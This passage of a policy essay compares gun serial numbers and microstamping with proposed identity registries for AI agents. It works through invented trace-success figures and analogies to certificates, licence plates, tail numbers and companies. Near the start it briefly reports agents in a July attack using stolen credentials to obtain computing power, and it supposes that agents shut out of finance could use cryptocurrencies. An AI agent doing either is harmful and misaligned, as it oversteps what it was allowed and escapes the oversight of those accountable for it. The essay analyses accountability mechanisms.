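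The argument depends on how hard it is for agents to get resources elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues warn that agents shut out of ordinary finance could turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in way to identify users. The agents in the July attack used stolen credentials, which are a way to get computing power without paying for it.

### Gun makers' and AI developers' incentives

AI developers could have a commercial reason to cooperate that gun makers never had. Buyers gain nothing from a microstamp in their pistol, whereas an agent ID could help a customer if it gave the agent access to more websites. Developers would then compete to offer IDs, unless websites used the IDs mainly to block agents.

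Gun makers have a federal liability shield, and AI developers have no equivalent. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 protects gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products, so makers gain little by being able to show who bought a gun. According to Futurism's *Not Our Problem*, OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect companies from liability when AI causes "critical harms", including mass deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI said it supports approaches that focus on reducing serious risks from the most advanced systems.

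A developer that victims can sue has a reason to keep records that could show a customer was at fault. But the same records may reveal the developer's own mistakes, which gives it a reason to delete them. Liability alone may therefore not lead developers to keep good logs, and a separate duty to keep certain records may be necessary.

### Hypothetical success rates

The formula for a successful trace can show how much these differences might matter. The inputs below are invented because nobody has measured most of them.

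Suppose that soon after a microstamping mandate starts, 5% of pistols used in crimes were sold with an engraved firing pin. If 90% of those pins are intact and 94% of their codes are legible, examiners would get a readable code in about 4% of cases.

Suppose that 80% of harmful acts by AI agents are committed by hosted agents, which all have IDs, and the rest by self-run agents, which have none. Services ask for an ID 30% of the time, 90% of the IDs they see are genuine, and the registry supplies a name for 95% of those. Investigators would then get the right principal's name in about 21% of cases.

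| Hypothetical case | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microstamps, soon after a mandate starts | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.94 | 4% |
| Agents, when few services ask for an ID | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.95 | 21% |
| Agents, when most services ask | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 | 62% |
| Agents, when most services ask and offenders move to self-run models | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 | 15% |

The microstamp figure covers only the steps up to getting a readable code. It leaves out the search for a sales record, so the real gap between microstamps and agent IDs would be slightly wider. None of the results accounts for names that turn out to be useless.

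If services asked for identifiers 90% of the time instead of 30%, investigators' success rate would triple, from 21% to 62%, as long as offenders didn't react. But if offenders moved away from hosted agents, investigators would do worse than before once the hosted share of harmful acts fell from 80% to below about 27% (0.8 × 0.3 ÷ 0.9).

The drop to 15% overstates the problem because it assumes that services admit agents without IDs. If offenders made 1,000 attempts, 800 of them with self-run agents, services that refused agents without IDs would turn away 720 of the self-run agents and admit the other 80, along with all 200 hosted agents. There would be 280 harmful acts instead of 1,000, and investigators would get the right name in about 154 of them, or 55%.

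That is probably too optimistic, because some of the refused agents would find another way in. If half of them did so by passing for human or breaking into a system, there would be 640 harmful acts, with the right name in 24% of them. The checks would still have prevented more than a third of the harm, whereas a missing serial number on a gun does not prevent any shootings.

Offenders who act repeatedly are also easier to find, but one operator's acts are not independent. Someone who runs their own model leaves no ID in any of them, and someone who uses a stolen ID may use it every time. If each act had an independent 21% chance of being traced correctly, ten acts would produce at least one correct name about 90% of the time. If only the service's request and the registry's answer vary between acts, that figure falls to about 69%. More acts could never raise it above 72%, the share of operators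 in this example who use hosted agents and genuine IDs.

The hosted share is the least certain input. The July 2026 incidents involved AI companies' own agents, so they do not show how many criminals would use hosted models or how quickly they would switch.

### Website certificates, licence plates and tail numbers

People who propose agent IDs usually compare them to systems other than gun tracing. Chan and colleagues mention the serial numbers on consumer products, but also website certificates and aircraft tail numbers. Hadfield and colleagues choose licence plates. These are better comparisons than guns for checks made before an act, but less useful for predicting how people who don't want to be found will behave. Chan and colleagues give no figures on how often such systems lead to a wrongdoer.

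Website certificates are the most encouraging precedent for adoption. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the web address it asked for and set up an encrypted connection. Chan and colleagues point out that certificates became normal without central enforcement, because browsers warned users about sites that lacked them and search engines and other organisations pressed for their use. A few large services or AI assistants could put similar pressure on agents. But a certificate mainly protects the visitor, and a fraudulent shop can get one too. The site can't use it to find out who is behind a visitor's agent. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, has joined the advisory council of a group trying to build an open identity system for this purpose, according to The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*.

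A gun's serial number is more like a car's vehicle identification number than its licence plate. Car makers must generally put an identification number on each car, much as gun makers must number each gun, as The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, notes. A licence plate links the car to its current registration, which owners have to renew, and police can stop a car without a plate, whereas most American gun records stop at the first retail buyer. The registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose would issue something closer to a licence plate than to a serial number.

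Licence plates also suggest a way to treat self-run models. Cars generally need plates on public roads but not on private land. The law could likewise let people run any model on their own computers and require registration only when an agent deals with a bank or a phone company. This would protect much private use, but it would be harder to enforce than the rule for cars, because police patrol the roads, while private companies run most of the services agents use and each would have to do its own checking.

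Buytaert uses cars as an example of rules that each apply to whoever controls a particular decision. Governments set safety standards for carmakers, license drivers separately, and require bars to hold licences that can be revoked. For AI, Buytaert would make developers responsible for testing and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Under this approach, an identifier would sometimes have to lead to several parties, since the principal may not have made the harmful decision. Gun tracing does this to a limited extent, because a trace also passes through the dealer and can expose a careless one.

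Aircraft tail numbers are a good model for a smaller group of agents. Regulators and operators can use a tail number to look up an aircraft's incidents and maintenance history and judge whether it is safe. An agent that manages a company's payments for years could have a similar history. But there are relatively few aircraft, and each is expensive and can't be copied quickly. Keeping such a history makes no sense for an agent that exists only long enough to compare two hotel prices.

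Rajagopalan proposes a six-layer system for AI agents, drawing on aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. The layers are registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's life, and suspension. Gun tracing relies on registration, identification and some lifetime traceability. It has no general counterpart to financial responsibility, and cancelling a gun's serial number does not stop anyone from using the gun.

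If agents ever become legal persons, they could also be compared to companies. A company must register an address and someone who can receive legal papers, so people can sue it without finding its shareholders. Hadfield thinks agents may eventually need the same arrangement. Rajagopalan is sceptical because nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question or replace. An agent without such a person could be named in a lawsuit, but there might be no assets to collect and nobody to shut it down. Arbel and colleagues try to avoid this by requiring every A-corp to have identifiable human owners.

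Hadfield also argues that private registries can govern only relations among their members and the parties to a transaction, so protecting everyone else would require a public one. In a later proposal, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu say that industry could start without new law. A private scheme could work for a shop that joins it, but someone who gets a scam call from an agent would not be a member and would depend on the phone company or the police to get the name.
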